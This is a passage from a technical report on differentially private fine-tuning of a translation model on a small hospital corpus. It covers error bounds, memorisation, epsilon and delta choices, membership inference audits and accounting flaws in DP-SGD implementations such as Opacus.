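| 1,065 | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.94 |
| 22,051 | 0.0067 | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| 4,551,054 | 0.00047 | 0.000022 | 0.00022 |

At epsilon 1, the privacy error equals the sampling error at 10,000 records. The privacy error is three times the sampling error with the 1,065 clinical records, and about a twentieth of it with the 4.5 million records of WMT-16. At epsilon 0.1, the two errors are equal at a million records. For known algorithms, the privacy error is also larger by a factor of roughly √ln(1/δ), which is 4.3 at a delta of 10^-8. With this factor included, the two errors at epsilon 1 are equal at about 184,000 records instead of 10,000.

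For a model with 300 million trained parameters, the same formula puts the crossover at 300 million records at epsilon 1. With 1,065 records, the privacy error would be 16, far above the value of 1 at which the data may be useless. This worst case would rule out the hospital's plan, but it would also rule out many private training runs that have worked, so it does not describe real fine-tuning well.

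### Does the number of parameters matter?

Earlier experiments seemed to confirm that private training reduces accuracy more in large models. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared two image networks trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5. ResNet50 had much lower test accuracy than the smaller ResNet18, although the two did equally well without noise. The paper also proved that, in a simple model with two classes of normally distributed data, the private error rate approaches that of random guessing as the number of dimensions grows. The proof adds noise to every record before learning starts, which is much harsher than adding noise to a sum of gradients, as DP-SGD does.

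Bao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the number of input features. On a breast cancer dataset, a small, carefully chosen subset of the features gave a private model that was 11.5 percentage points more accurate than one using all the features. In some cases, even a random subset gave better accuracy than the full set.

But large pretrained language models work well with private fine-tuning, and larger ones often do better than smaller ones. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because performance depends on the number of directions in which the loss changes appreciably, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

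To make this precise, they considered how much of the gradient remains outside the best k directions. Suppose the length of that remainder is at most G/k^c, where G is the largest possible gradient length and c is greater than 1/2. The expected excess loss on new data is then at most a constant times

GD × [1/√N + (√ln(1/δ)/(εN))^(2c/(1+2c))]

Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones. The formula no longer includes the number of parameters. With 1,065 records, epsilon = 1, delta = 10^-8 and c = 1, the second term is about 0.025, slightly below the sampling term of 0.031.

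This result depends on strong assumptions:

- The loss is convex, which is not true of a deep network's loss.
- The parameters can move freely, without having to stay inside a fixed region.
- The gradient's remainder shrinks fast enough everywhere, not just along the path that training happens to take.
- Training runs for a number of updates on the order of N² + d(log d)². For 300 million parameters, this is more than a hundred billion, compared with 125 in the clinical run.

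The theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues because it assumes the parameters can move freely. In their hard example, the gradient has only one direction, but the learner has to discover privately which of many possible directions it is. That example would have no best solution if the parameters did not have to stay inside the ball. Having few gradient directions therefore does not by itself remove the dependence on d.

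Li and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, fine-tuning about 7 million parameters of DistilRoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used at least 60,000 examples and an epsilon of 8. The private model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They then collected the gradients from 2,000 updates, found the 100 directions that accounted for the largest share of them, and trained again using only the part of each gradient that lay in those directions. Accuracy was as high as before, even though they still added noise to all 7 million parameters.

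This is good evidence that noise in millions of unimportant directions can be harmless, but it does not show that the same is true when training on a thousand clinical notes. The researchers used gradients without noise to find the 100 directions, so the experiment was a diagnosis and not a private training method. They call the evidence incomplete and say tests on other models and tasks are needed.

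Their setting was also much easier than the hospital's. By the formula √d/(Nμ), the noise over the whole run was only about 0.03 times the largest possible signal, compared with 83 times for the clinical corpus at epsilon 1. If only 100 directions mattered for the clinical model as well, its effective ratio would fall from 83 to about 0.05. The clinical model's score of about 0.5 BLEU suggests that this assumption does not hold, though unsuitable training settings could also explain the low score.

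### Rare examples and the need to memorise

The bounds on averages concern what many records share. A model may also need to memorize individual records, and differential privacy directly restricts this. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many kinds of example, most of them rare. Among clinical notes, a rare kind might be notes about an uncommon disease or notes containing an abbreviation that only one ward uses.

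Suppose a kind occurs only once in the training data. It may be too rare to matter again, or it may have a true frequency of about 1/N and turn up regularly in future notes. One example isn't enough to tell which. Memorising the example brings no benefit if the kind never matters again, but ignoring it adds about 1/N to the error rate if the kind recurs. The most accurate learner therefore memorises the example in both cases.

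Feldman measures the memorisation of an example as the increase in the probability that the model labels it correctly when it is included in the training data. At epsilon 1, with a negligible delta, this increase cannot exceed 0.46 under any private method. For DP-SGD at epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-8, the limit is about 0.08. It rises to about 0.49 at epsilon 8, which helps to explain why models trained with weak privacy guarantees can be much more accurate.

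To estimate the loss in accuracy, Feldman assumes 50,000 kinds of examples whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible rate. That best possible rate is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

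Repeating the calculation for the size of the clinical corpus shows how rare examples dominate a small dataset:

| | 1,065 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples that are the only one of their kind | 50% | 17% |
| Training examples of kinds seen at most ten times | 75% | 41% |
| Future cases of kinds seen one to ten times | 26% | 25% |
| Future cases of kinds never seen | 50% | 17% |

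Half of the future cases belong to kinds that the small corpus does not contain, so even a model trained without privacy would have to guess at them. Of the other half, about 50% belong to kinds with ten or fewer examples, compared with 30% in the larger sample. A strict guarantee therefore blocks a larger share of what a model could learn from a small corpus, but there is also less to learn from it.

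More recent theory supports the link between small samples and memorisation. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, show that for several simple two-class problems, an accurate learner with only a few examples, each consisting of d numbers, must retain on the order of d bits of information about its training data. This requirement shrinks as the number of examples grows. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorisation can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

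There is less evidence for translation. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of Feldman's theory on language tasks, and notes that earlier work on machine translation had assumed the theory without testing it. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also questions how closely the theory's settings resemble typical datasets. Feldman's proofs concern classification, where each example has one label. A translation contains many words, and a model can learn most of them from other sentences.

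### Why fine-tuning needs less memorisation

Feldman's argument applies only where the model cannot infer the right answer from its other training. Pretraining already teaches a model a great deal of vocabulary and grammar. In the Zipf example with 1,065 examples, failing to fit the unique ones raises error by about 8 percentage points if a model trained without them would get such cases wrong 90% of the time. If pretraining reduces that rate to 5%, the increase is only about 0.4 points.

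Pretraining also eases the group privacy limit, because the model starts from a higher probability of success. If the pretrained model translates a rare term correctly 20% of the time, ten training sentences could raise this to at most 87% under DP-SGD at epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-8. For a term that starts at 0.01%, the limit is 4%. These are upper limits, and actual training may achieve much less.

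The two-point loss that Li and colleagues found on film reviews is consistent with this account, since their model had already learned most of what it needed for the task. Private training would help the hospital least with the vocabulary for which it most needs its own data, such as a new drug name or a local abbreviation. Feldman's analysis also implies that accuracy falls more for patients from less common groups, because more of their notes are rare examples.

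### The noise threshold for shuffled batches

Ertan and van Dijk's *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* gives a narrower limit that applies only to DP-SGD. With M shuffled batches per epoch, a σ below 1/√(2 ln M) gives a worst-case attacker a large advantage after one epoch. For M = 4, the threshold is 0.60, and below it the attacker's detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 38 percentage points. For M = 4,000, the threshold is 0.25 and the gap is at least 45 percentage points.

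The proof uses a simple attack. The attacker sees M noisy numbers, one of which is shifted if the patient's note is in the data, and looks only at the largest. Among M draws of pure noise, the largest is typically no more than about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero, so a larger shift tends to stand out. More batches make the shifted number harder to detect, but because of the logarithm, a thousandfold increase in M lowers the required σ by only about 60%. The same threshold holds for Poisson sampling, with a somewhat smaller guaranteed advantage for the attacker.

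Reaching the threshold falls far short of a strong privacy guarantee. For CIFAR-10 in 12 batches per epoch, the threshold is 0.45, and a numerical accountant gives an epsilon of at least 11.1 after one epoch and 106.9 after 25. This much noise can already reduce accuracy. In one test on CIFAR-10 with 390 batches per epoch, it lowered accuracy after ten epochs from 80.1% to 40.4%. The researchers chose most training settings without noise and kept them fixed when they added it, so better tuning might recover some of the loss.

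Someone who can only submit sentences to the finished translation system knows far less than this worst-case attacker. The threshold does not depend directly on N. A thousand notes in batches of 250 and a million notes in batches of 250,000 both give M = 4, so both need a σ of at least 0.60.

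## Which epsilon values protect the people in a small dataset

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who knows every other note in the hospital's corpus still learns little about whether one patient's note is in it, but at 5 or more, the bound allows the attacker to become nearly certain. Any claim that a value that high is safe has to rely on something besides epsilon, such as a very small delta, the shape of Gaussian noise or the limits of real attackers.

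### From epsilon to an attacker's odds

Suppose a patient's employer thinks it as likely as not that her note is in the training data, and then examines the published model. If delta is negligible, nothing the employer finds can multiply the odds by more than e^ε. At epsilon 1, even odds can rise to 2.7 to 1, which is a certainty of 73%. At epsilon 5, they can rise to 148 to 1, or 99.3%. In general, a starting probability p can rise to at most

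p × e^ε / (1 − p + p × e^ε)

Few people in a city have a note in a corpus of a thousand, so the employer may start from a much weaker suspicion. A model trained at epsilon 1 can raise a 1% suspicion to only 2.7%, but one trained at epsilon 5 can raise it to 60%.

An attacker who tests many people cares more about error rates. The false-positive rate α is the share of absent people whom the attack wrongly flags, and the miss rate β is the share of present people whom it fails to flag. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, gives the rule that connects them. Multiply either error rate by e^ε and add the other, and the total must be at least 1 − δ. Ignoring delta, this means

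e^ε × α + β ≥ 1 and α + e^ε × β ≥ 1

With a false-positive rate of 1% and an epsilon of 1, the miss rate must be at least 97.3%, so the attack detects at most 2.7% of the people in the dataset. At epsilon 5, e^ε × α is 1.48, so the first inequality holds whatever the miss rate, and the second allows a detection rate of up to 99.3%. The first inequality stops limiting the miss rate at an epsilon of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

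| Epsilon | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 99.996% |

Statisticians interpret epsilon both as a limit on changes in belief and as a limit on error rates. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) applies both interpretations to the 2020 US census.

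The table covers every private method, including ones that leak as much as the definition allows. DP-SGD leaks less when delta is tiny, because its noise is Gaussian. With a delta of 10^-8, the two bell curves for epsilon 5 have centres 0.88 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best possible attack then detects about 7% of the people who are present, compared with 99.3% for a method that leaks the maximum. It detects 1.7% at epsilon 1, 16% at epsilon 8 and 24% at epsilon 10. At epsilon 1, an attacker who starts from even odds would reach 73% certainty in about three of every ten million training runs that include the patient's note.

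An epsilon of 5 is therefore less alarming for DP-SGD than it looks. It still leaks information, since blind guessing at the same 1% false-positive rate would detect only 1% of the people in the dataset.

### Views on an acceptable budget

Ponomareva and colleagues sort epsilon values into three tiers and urge practitioners to choose the lowest tier they can reach. They consider protection strong when epsilon is at most 1, and reasonable for many applications when it is at most 10. Above 10, they do not accept epsilon alone as evidence that the data is anonymous, and suggest further steps before release, such as testing the model with attacks or removing sensitive text from the training data. The tiers apply when the guarantee covers all of a person's records together, or when each person contributes at most one record.

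The case for an epsilon of 10 is mostly practical. Complex models tend to keep acceptable accuracy at around that value, and many groups already aim for it. Its proponents concede that it lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of 22,026, which is a weak guarantee. Some large deployments have used similar values. The US Census Bureau used 12.2 for demonstration data, and Google used 8.9 for a Spanish keyboard model, counting everything on one device as one record. Both had data from far more than a thousand people.

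Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the official US advice, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, for NIST in March 2025. In the earlier draft, NIST (2023) reported a consensus that an epsilon of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases. NIST was less sure about values between 1 and 20, which many deployments use. In experiments, values near the top of that range did not always protect people, but the outcome depended heavily on the situation.

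In *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022), Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues do not regard any epsilon between 1 and 10 as safe. They compare epsilon with randomised response, a survey technique in which people answer a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully only some of the time. A version with two coin flips produces 75% true answers and has an epsilon of about 1.1. At epsilon 8, 99.97% of the answers would be true, so the technique would hide almost nothing. They also cite Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, who suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases ln 3 (about 1.1). They argue that training at a large epsilon just adds noise, and that only experiments can establish how much it protects anyone.

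The comparison is fair for epsilon alone but overstates the risk of DP-SGD with a tiny delta. At epsilon 8 and a delta of 10^-8, an attacker who starts from even odds and guesses as well as possible is right about 75% of the time, the same as with the coin flips. DP-SGD is worse in rare cases, because about 0.3% of runs that include the patient's note would leave the attacker more than 99% sure, while the coin flips never leave anyone more than 75% sure.

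Cyffers thinks the dispute over the right epsilon distracts from harder questions. Privacy risk is difficult to estimate under any definition, and the same epsilon protects some secrets better than others. When randomised response hides which of 3,790 emojis someone chose, it gives a wrong answer 99.9% of the time at an epsilon of 1.1 and a true answer 75% of the time at an epsilon of about 9.3. By the same reasoning, it is much harder for an attacker to work out a surname from thousands of possibilities than to work out whether a patient has HIV. Both attacks target the contents of a note, so the replacement definition applies, and an epsilon of 5 under the add-or-remove definition may become 10 under replacement.

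Cyffers argues that only the order of magnitude of epsilon matters, and that it matters less than what counts as a record and which data the guarantee leaves out. If every known method needs a large epsilon for some task, either researchers have not yet learned to do that task privately or the task is to learn the information that should stay private. Cyffers still accepts using DP-SGD at a high epsilon, as long as the trainer does not claim full protection. On this view, if the hospital raises epsilon until its translations become useful, it should not call the result private.

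None of these researchers disputes that an epsilon of 1 is a strong guarantee. They disagree about the range from 1 to 10, and much of that disagreement is about how much an attacker can do in practice.

### Attackers weaker than the worst case

The worst-case attacker knows the other notes and the noisy gradients, but someone who types sentences into a finished translation system does not. Defenders of epsilon values near 10 argue that such a person would learn far less than the epsilon bound allows.

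Researchers test this argument with privacy audits. They plant unusual records in the training data, attack the resulting model, and calculate the smallest epsilon that could explain the attack's success. Ponomareva and colleagues review audits up to 2023. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see every update, the audited epsilon came close to the theoretical one, so an attacker with that access can nearly achieve the worst case. When the attacker saw only the final model's predictions, the audited epsilon stayed far below the theoretical one, even with strong attacks. Cyffers reports that audits have since become more precise and efficient.

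The gap is wider for attacks that try to recover training text. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a large language model for which an epsilon of 320 reduced the success of such attacks fifteenfold, and another model that memorised much less even at an epsilon of 10^9. These attackers had to reconstruct a whole passage with only general knowledge of the data. We can infer little from these results about an attacker who already has a patient's note and wants to know whether the hospital trained on it.

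Blanco-Justicia and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a table of census records, at epsilons from about 0.1 to nearly 500. They measured each attack's advantage, which is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. For CIFAR-10, the advantage was 0.64 without protection and between 0.09 and 0.15 with DP-SGD, with no clear trend as epsilon rose. Combining two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large parameters, reduced the advantage to 0.10 and gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for DP-SGD at epsilon 8. The researchers concluded that these remedies offer similar practical protection with less loss of accuracy.

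The measurements are too coarse to show that epsilon makes no difference. On MNIST at an epsilon of 0.11, the measured advantage was 0.20, but no attack can have a true advantage above about 0.06 at that epsilon, or 0.11 under the replacement definition. Chance probably inflated the measured figure, because it was the best result from many attacks on many subsets of the data. The private models may all have leaked less than this test could detect.

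Failed attacks also give only a lower limit on leakage. Someone may invent a better attack after the hospital has released its model, and dropout guarantees no upper limit on what that attack could reveal. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat audits as a supplement to differential privacy. They suggest that an epsilon of up to 10 might be acceptable for a system that only answers queries, if the strongest known audit gives a value ten times lower.

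### Why small datasets expose people most

The argument from weaker attackers is least reassuring for a small dataset, because realistic attacks are difficult partly when the dataset contains many other records. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this protection grows as a dataset gets larger in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned image classifiers without differential privacy, mostly by training a new final layer on top of a network already trained on a large image collection.

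Tobaben and colleagues used a strong attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many imitation models, called shadow models, on data similar to the private data, and includes the record in question in the training data for about half of them. The attacker then checks whether the real model's output for that record looks more like the outputs of the shadow models trained with it or those trained without it. The study used 256 shadow models for each attack.

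The attack's advantage fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples halved it. To see why, suppose a simplified classifier stores the average of each class. With 100 examples in a class, one example moves the average by about a hundredth of its own distance from the centre. The attacker doesn't know the other 99, and chance variation among them moves the average by about a tenth of the typical spread. One example's effect is therefore about a tenth as large as this variation. With 10,000 examples, it is about a hundredth as large. Variation among the other records helps hide each example, as the noise added by DP-SGD does.

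Tobaben and colleagues then estimated how many examples a two-class problem would need for the attack's detection rate to fall to the limit that differential privacy sets at a delta of 10^-5:

| Epsilon whose limit the attack has to meet | Examples per class, average record, 10% false positives | Examples per class, average record, 0.1% false positives | Examples per class, most exposed record, 10% false positives |
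|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |

The low false-positive rate matters because an attacker who confidently identifies even a few people does real harm. At a rate of 10%, most of the people flagged may not be in the dataset, so anyone flagged can easily deny being in it. At 0.1%, meeting the limit for the average record takes roughly 60 to 120 times as many examples at the same epsilon.

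The figures for the most exposed record are extrapolations far beyond any dataset in the experiments. They are so large because that record's protection grows slowly as the dataset grows. On a set of medical images, the attacker's advantage against it fell in inverse proportion to roughly the 0.27th power of the number of examples, so halving the advantage would take about 13 times as many examples. The decline was somewhat steeper for the largest training sets. A patient with a rare disease is similarly exposed, because few other patients' notes resemble hers.

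A two-class problem the size of the clinical corpus would have about 530 examples per class. Extending the trend in the table to that size gives a detection rate of about 1.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, roughly six times the limit for epsilon 1. This estimate is only a rough guide for the hospital, because the trend comes from image classification and the hospital's task is translation. The attack also tended to work better with more classes, and published results for networks trained from scratch showed more leakage than the trend predicted.

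Tobaben and colleagues warn against comparing these results with models trained by DP-SGD at the same epsilon. The limits are worst cases, and a model trained with DP-SGD at epsilon 1 would leak far less to this attack than the limit allows. An ordinary model trained on 19,000 examples per class is therefore less private than a DP-SGD model at epsilon 1.

The power law also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the other training records. A hospital staff member who has read most of the notes could subtract much of their effect, and the natural protection might disappear. DP-SGD's guarantee would hold against that person too.

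The researchers add that private training often loses almost no accuracy with tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pretrained model. Natural protection for the average record therefore becomes substantial at about the dataset size where formal protection stops reducing accuracy much. The hospital has too few notes to get substantial natural protection or to add formal protection without a larger loss of accuracy.

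### Why delta has to stay far below 1/N

Even a tiny epsilon gives little protection if delta is too large for the corpus. In its draft, NIST describes a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes that person's record unchanged. This procedure satisfies the definition as long as delta is above 1/N, where N is the number of records. With 1,065 notes, a delta of 0.001 would be enough. The procedure would expose a patient every time, even though the hospital could truthfully tell each patient that their risk of exposure was below one in a thousand.

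In the pessimistic case described earlier, the expected number of exposed records is delta times N. Delta therefore has to start well below 1/N and shrink at least as fast as 1/N as the dataset grows.

Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/N^1.1 as an example of a suitable delta. This is a weak rule for a small corpus because it puts the expected number, N times delta, at 1/N^0.1, which is 0.5 for the clinical corpus and still 0.2 for WMT-16. It makes more sense to choose an acceptable expected number and divide it by N to get delta. To keep the expected number below 0.001, the hospital would need a delta of just under 10^-6.

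Researchers have often chosen delta less carefully in published work. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list one paper that used a delta of 10^-3 for 48,842 census records, which would allow about 49 expected exposures in the pessimistic case. Several others used 10^-5 for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 or the 60,000 of MNIST, which would allow about 0.5 or 0.6 expected exposures.

In DP-SGD, a larger delta lowers the reported epsilon of a given run but does not cause anyone's record to be published at random. A run with an epsilon of 5 at a delta of 10^-8 has an epsilon of about 2.7 at a delta of 10^-3, although the model and its leakage are the same. But if the hospital fixes epsilon in advance, a larger delta weakens protection because the software adds less noise.

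NIST's draft therefore warns against comparing epsilons reported at different deltas. It suggests converting to a delta of 10^-5 in most cases. At that delta, the expected number of exposed notes in the clinical corpus would be about 0.01 in the pessimistic case.

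## How a reported epsilon can understate the privacy loss

A reported epsilon reflects patients' actual privacy protection only if the training run matches the calculation behind it. A run can depart from that calculation in how it forms batches, what number it divides the noisy gradient sum by, and how the trainer chooses settings such as the learning rate. With a thousand notes, a badly chosen divisor can do the most damage, but it is the easiest mistake to correct.

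### Shuffled batches with an epsilon for Poisson sampling

Most accountants assume Poisson sampling, which draws each record independently for every batch. As *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* points out, most practical systems shuffle the records into fixed batches but still report the epsilon for Poisson sampling.

A small example shows why the two guarantees differ. Suppose twelve notes form four batches of three, and the model has one parameter. The patient's clipped gradient is 1, and every other note's is −1. The attacker knows this and wants to find out whether the patient's note is real or a blank with a gradient of 0. (Researchers use a blank here because fixed batches need a fixed number of records. The Poisson epsilon is the same as for removing the note.)

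With shuffling, every batch without the patient's note holds three other notes and sums to −3. Her batch holds only two others, so it sums to −1 if her note is real and −2 if it is blank. Either sum differs from −3, which helps the attacker find her batch despite the noise. Under Poisson sampling, each note is included independently, so the attacker can't use the other notes to infer which batches contain hers.

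*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap using an example of this kind. For one epoch of 10,000 batches with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10^-6, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Processing the records in a fixed, known order gives about 11.00, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level. With σ = 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that substantial gaps remain over several epochs.

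This gap depends on the number of batches per epoch, not directly on the number of records. Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling is at least as private as using a fixed order. With a fixed order, each record is used once per epoch, and μ is √E/σ after E epochs. With M batches per epoch and a large σ, Poisson sampling gives a μ about √M times smaller. Reporting the Poisson value for a shuffled run can therefore understate μ by a factor of up to about 100 with 10,000 batches per epoch, but only up to about 2 with the clinical run's five.

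If the hospital shuffled its notes but reported a Poisson epsilon of 1, the true value would be at most about 1.9. In the example with opposing gradients, it would be barely above 1, because a σ of 14 hides the patient's batch well. Chua and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this example is the worst case.

### Sampling schemes that close the gap

*Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) describes balls-and-bins sampling, which van Dijk and Ertan also analysed. Each record goes into one random batch per epoch, independently of the others, so batch sizes vary and the patient's note no longer pushes another note out of its batch. In the paper's tests, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling at the same σ, and the privacy guarantees were similar to or better than those of Poisson sampling.

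Random allocation is a more general scheme in which each record takes part in k randomly chosen updates out of t. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) treats balls-and-bins sampling as the case k = 1 and develops a faster accountant for random allocation. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) calls random allocation the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling and says that tight accounting for shuffling is still an open problem.

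Both Poisson sampling and random allocation require the trainer to keep batch sizes secret. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, point out that this is hard when a server collects gradients from many devices, because the server can count the messages. A cap on batch size causes a separate problem, because removing the patient's note from a full batch can let another note take its place, which can shift the gradient sum by 2C instead of C.

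To fix this, they add a random number of dummy records with zero gradients to each batch. An extra dummy can then take the place of the patient's note, which keeps the shift at C and hides the true count. In their experiments, the best dummy distribution increased the privacy loss by less than 1% once the average number of dummies matched the standard deviation of the batch size. For the clinical run, that would be about 14 dummies in a batch of 256.

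With a small dataset, a simpler solution is to use every note in every update, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on sampling. The clinical run would compute about 133,000 note gradients instead of 32,000, and the noise on the averaged gradient would stay almost the same. The natural divisor would then be the number of notes, which creates a new problem.

### Dividing by a number that depends on the data

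The accountant's calculation covers the noisy sum of gradients, but DP-SGD then divides that sum. Wang and colleagues analysed the case where adding one record to the dataset changes the divisor.

Suppose the trainer divides the noisy gradient sum by qN, the expected batch size. Without the patient's note, the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/(qN). With her note, the standard deviation is σC/(q(N + 1)), or N/(N + 1) times as large. For a corpus of about 1,065 notes, the difference is just under 0.1%.

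A single coordinate reveals almost nothing about such a small difference, but the attacker can measure the spread of the noise across all d coordinates of the update, one per trained parameter. The relative error of that measurement is about 1/√(2d), or 0.004% for 300 million parameters. The attacker can ignore the thousand or so directions in which the notes' gradients lie and use the remaining directions, which contain only noise.

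Dividing the difference by the measurement error gives a distance between the attacker's two bell curves of

μ ≈ √(2d)/N

for a single update. The following table applies this to the three translation corpora. For comparison, an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 10^-8 allows a μ of only 0.196 for the whole run.

| Corpus | Change in noise level from one record | μ from this leak after one update |
|---|---|---|
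| WMT-16 | 0.00002% | 0.005 |
| Business dialogue | 0.005% | 1.1 |
| Clinical cases | 0.09% | 23 |

On WMT-16, the leak would raise epsilon by only about 5% over 125 updates. With the clinical corpus, an attacker who sees the first update could tell almost with certainty whether the patient's note is in the corpus, whatever σ the hospital uses. An attacker who can only submit sentences to the finished system doesn't see these coordinates, but the reported epsilon is supposed to hold against attackers who do.

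Dividing by the actual batch size leaks information differently, because the attacker can work out each batch's size from its noise level. Including the patient's note raises the expected size by q. In the clinical run, this adds about 30 on average to the total of all 125 batch sizes, which has a standard deviation of about 156. This difference alone gives a μ of about 0.19, as much as the entire budget for an epsilon of 1. Wang and colleagues likewise found a smaller discrepancy with this divisor than with the expected batch size.

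### Audits of small datasets and of Opacus

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions by running single updates thousands of times on pairs of tiny datasets that differed by one record. With synthetic data and two to five shared records, the measured leakage exceeded the standard guarantee. The leakage grew with the number of coordinates and generally shrank as records were added. They then audited four published training methods on sets of four and five images, and every method leaked more than the standard guarantee allows.

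The researchers chose conditions that make the leak easy to see, including a σ of 10, and didn't audit full training runs. For larger datasets, they calculated limits on the guarantee their analysis could provide. With 999 shared records, all four methods fell short of their claimed guarantees. With 59,999, the three methods that divide by the expected batch size still fell noticeably short, but the one that divides by the actual batch size came close to its claimed guarantee.

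They also checked which batch size successive versions of Opacus use by default when dividing the noisy sum. Versions 0.12 and 0.13 used the actual batch size, and versions 0.14 and 0.15 used the expected size. Their detailed table shows versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 rounding the expected size down to a whole number, although they date this change to version 1.5 in their introduction.

Rounding removes the leak for some datasets and makes it worse for others. If the hospital has 1,065 notes and a sampling rate of 1/5, the expected batch size is 213. Without the patient's note it is 212.8, which rounds down to a divisor of 212, so the noise level changes by about 0.5%. With 1,067 notes, removing one would leave the divisor at 213 and reveal nothing. A differential privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset, so it fails here even though many datasets are safe.

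*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault with a different kind of test. Its tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers and checks that values meant to be independent of the data stay the same. The tool found 13 privacy violations across 12 libraries. In Opacus, the expected batch size changed with the number of private records.

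Cebere had already reported the problem to Opacus in 2023. The report included an audit of a small dataset in which the accountant gave an epsilon of about 1.2 but the measured value was about 2.5. The two values agreed on large datasets. In February 2026, Cebere and colleagues wrote that the problem had still not been fixed. Wang and colleagues dispute that large datasets are safe. They calculated that the privacy guarantee can also be weaker than reported with about 140,000 records if one record changes the rounded divisor.

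### Why a fixed divisor works

Suppose the hospital fixes the divisor at 256 before counting its notes. The noise then has the same standard deviation with or without the patient's note, and the attacker can multiply the update by 256 to recover the noisy sum. The privacy accounting therefore covers everything the update reveals. Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee holds again whenever both datasets have the same divisor. Fixing the divisor does not harm the model, because changing the divisor slightly has the same effect as changing the learning rate slightly.

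If the trainer sets the sampling rate q to 256 divided by the number of notes, adding the patient's note makes every other note slightly less likely to enter a batch. Together, these small changes can shift the expected sum by as much as her own note does. The hospital should therefore also fix q in advance, for example at 0.24.

Alternatively, the hospital could treat the number of notes as public. Neighbouring datasets would then be identical except that one note is replaced with a blank, so N and the divisor would stay the same. This protects the contents of the patient's note but not the count. An attacker who knows there are 1,064 other notes and reads that the hospital trained on 1,065 can, without access to the model, infer that the patient's note was included. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries either ask users to enter a dataset size or use part of the privacy budget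 to release a noisy count.

### The cost of choosing settings

The accountant's epsilon covers one training run. Suppose the hospital trains 20 models with different learning rates, each at an epsilon of 1, and publishes the one that translates best. That choice depends on the notes, so it can leak information about them even if the other 19 models stay secret.

Suppose each trial has probability p of producing a bad model. The best of 20 is bad only if all 20 are, which has probability p^20. If the patient's note changes p by a factor of e^ε, it changes p^20 by a factor of e^(20ε). This 20-fold increase in epsilon is a worst case for private methods in general. With DP-SGD's Gaussian noise, even publishing all 20 models would multiply μ by only √20, which raises epsilon from 1 to about 5.

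Private selection reduces this privacy loss by making the number of trials random. The trainer fixes a list of settings and a probability distribution for the number of trials, draws that number, tries settings at random from the list, and publishes only the best model. A bad result might then mean that there were few trials, so the attacker learns less about the notes from it. If delta is zero and the number of trials follows a geometric distribution, the total epsilon is at most three times that of one trial, however many trials there are on average.

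Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke extended this approach in 2021 to other distributions and to Rényi differential privacy, which suits DP-SGD. For the clinical run with an average of 20 trials, their bound gives a total epsilon of about 2 if each trial has an epsilon of 1. Keeping the total at 1 would take roughly twice the noise in every trial. The hospital would also have to accept a 5% chance of drawing only one trial.

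This increase in epsilon doesn't depend on the number of records, but the extra noise interferes more with training on a small dataset. On WMT-16, doubling the noise raises the ratio of noise to the largest possible signal over the whole run from 0.02 to 0.04. On the clinical corpus, it raises the ratio from 83 to about 170.

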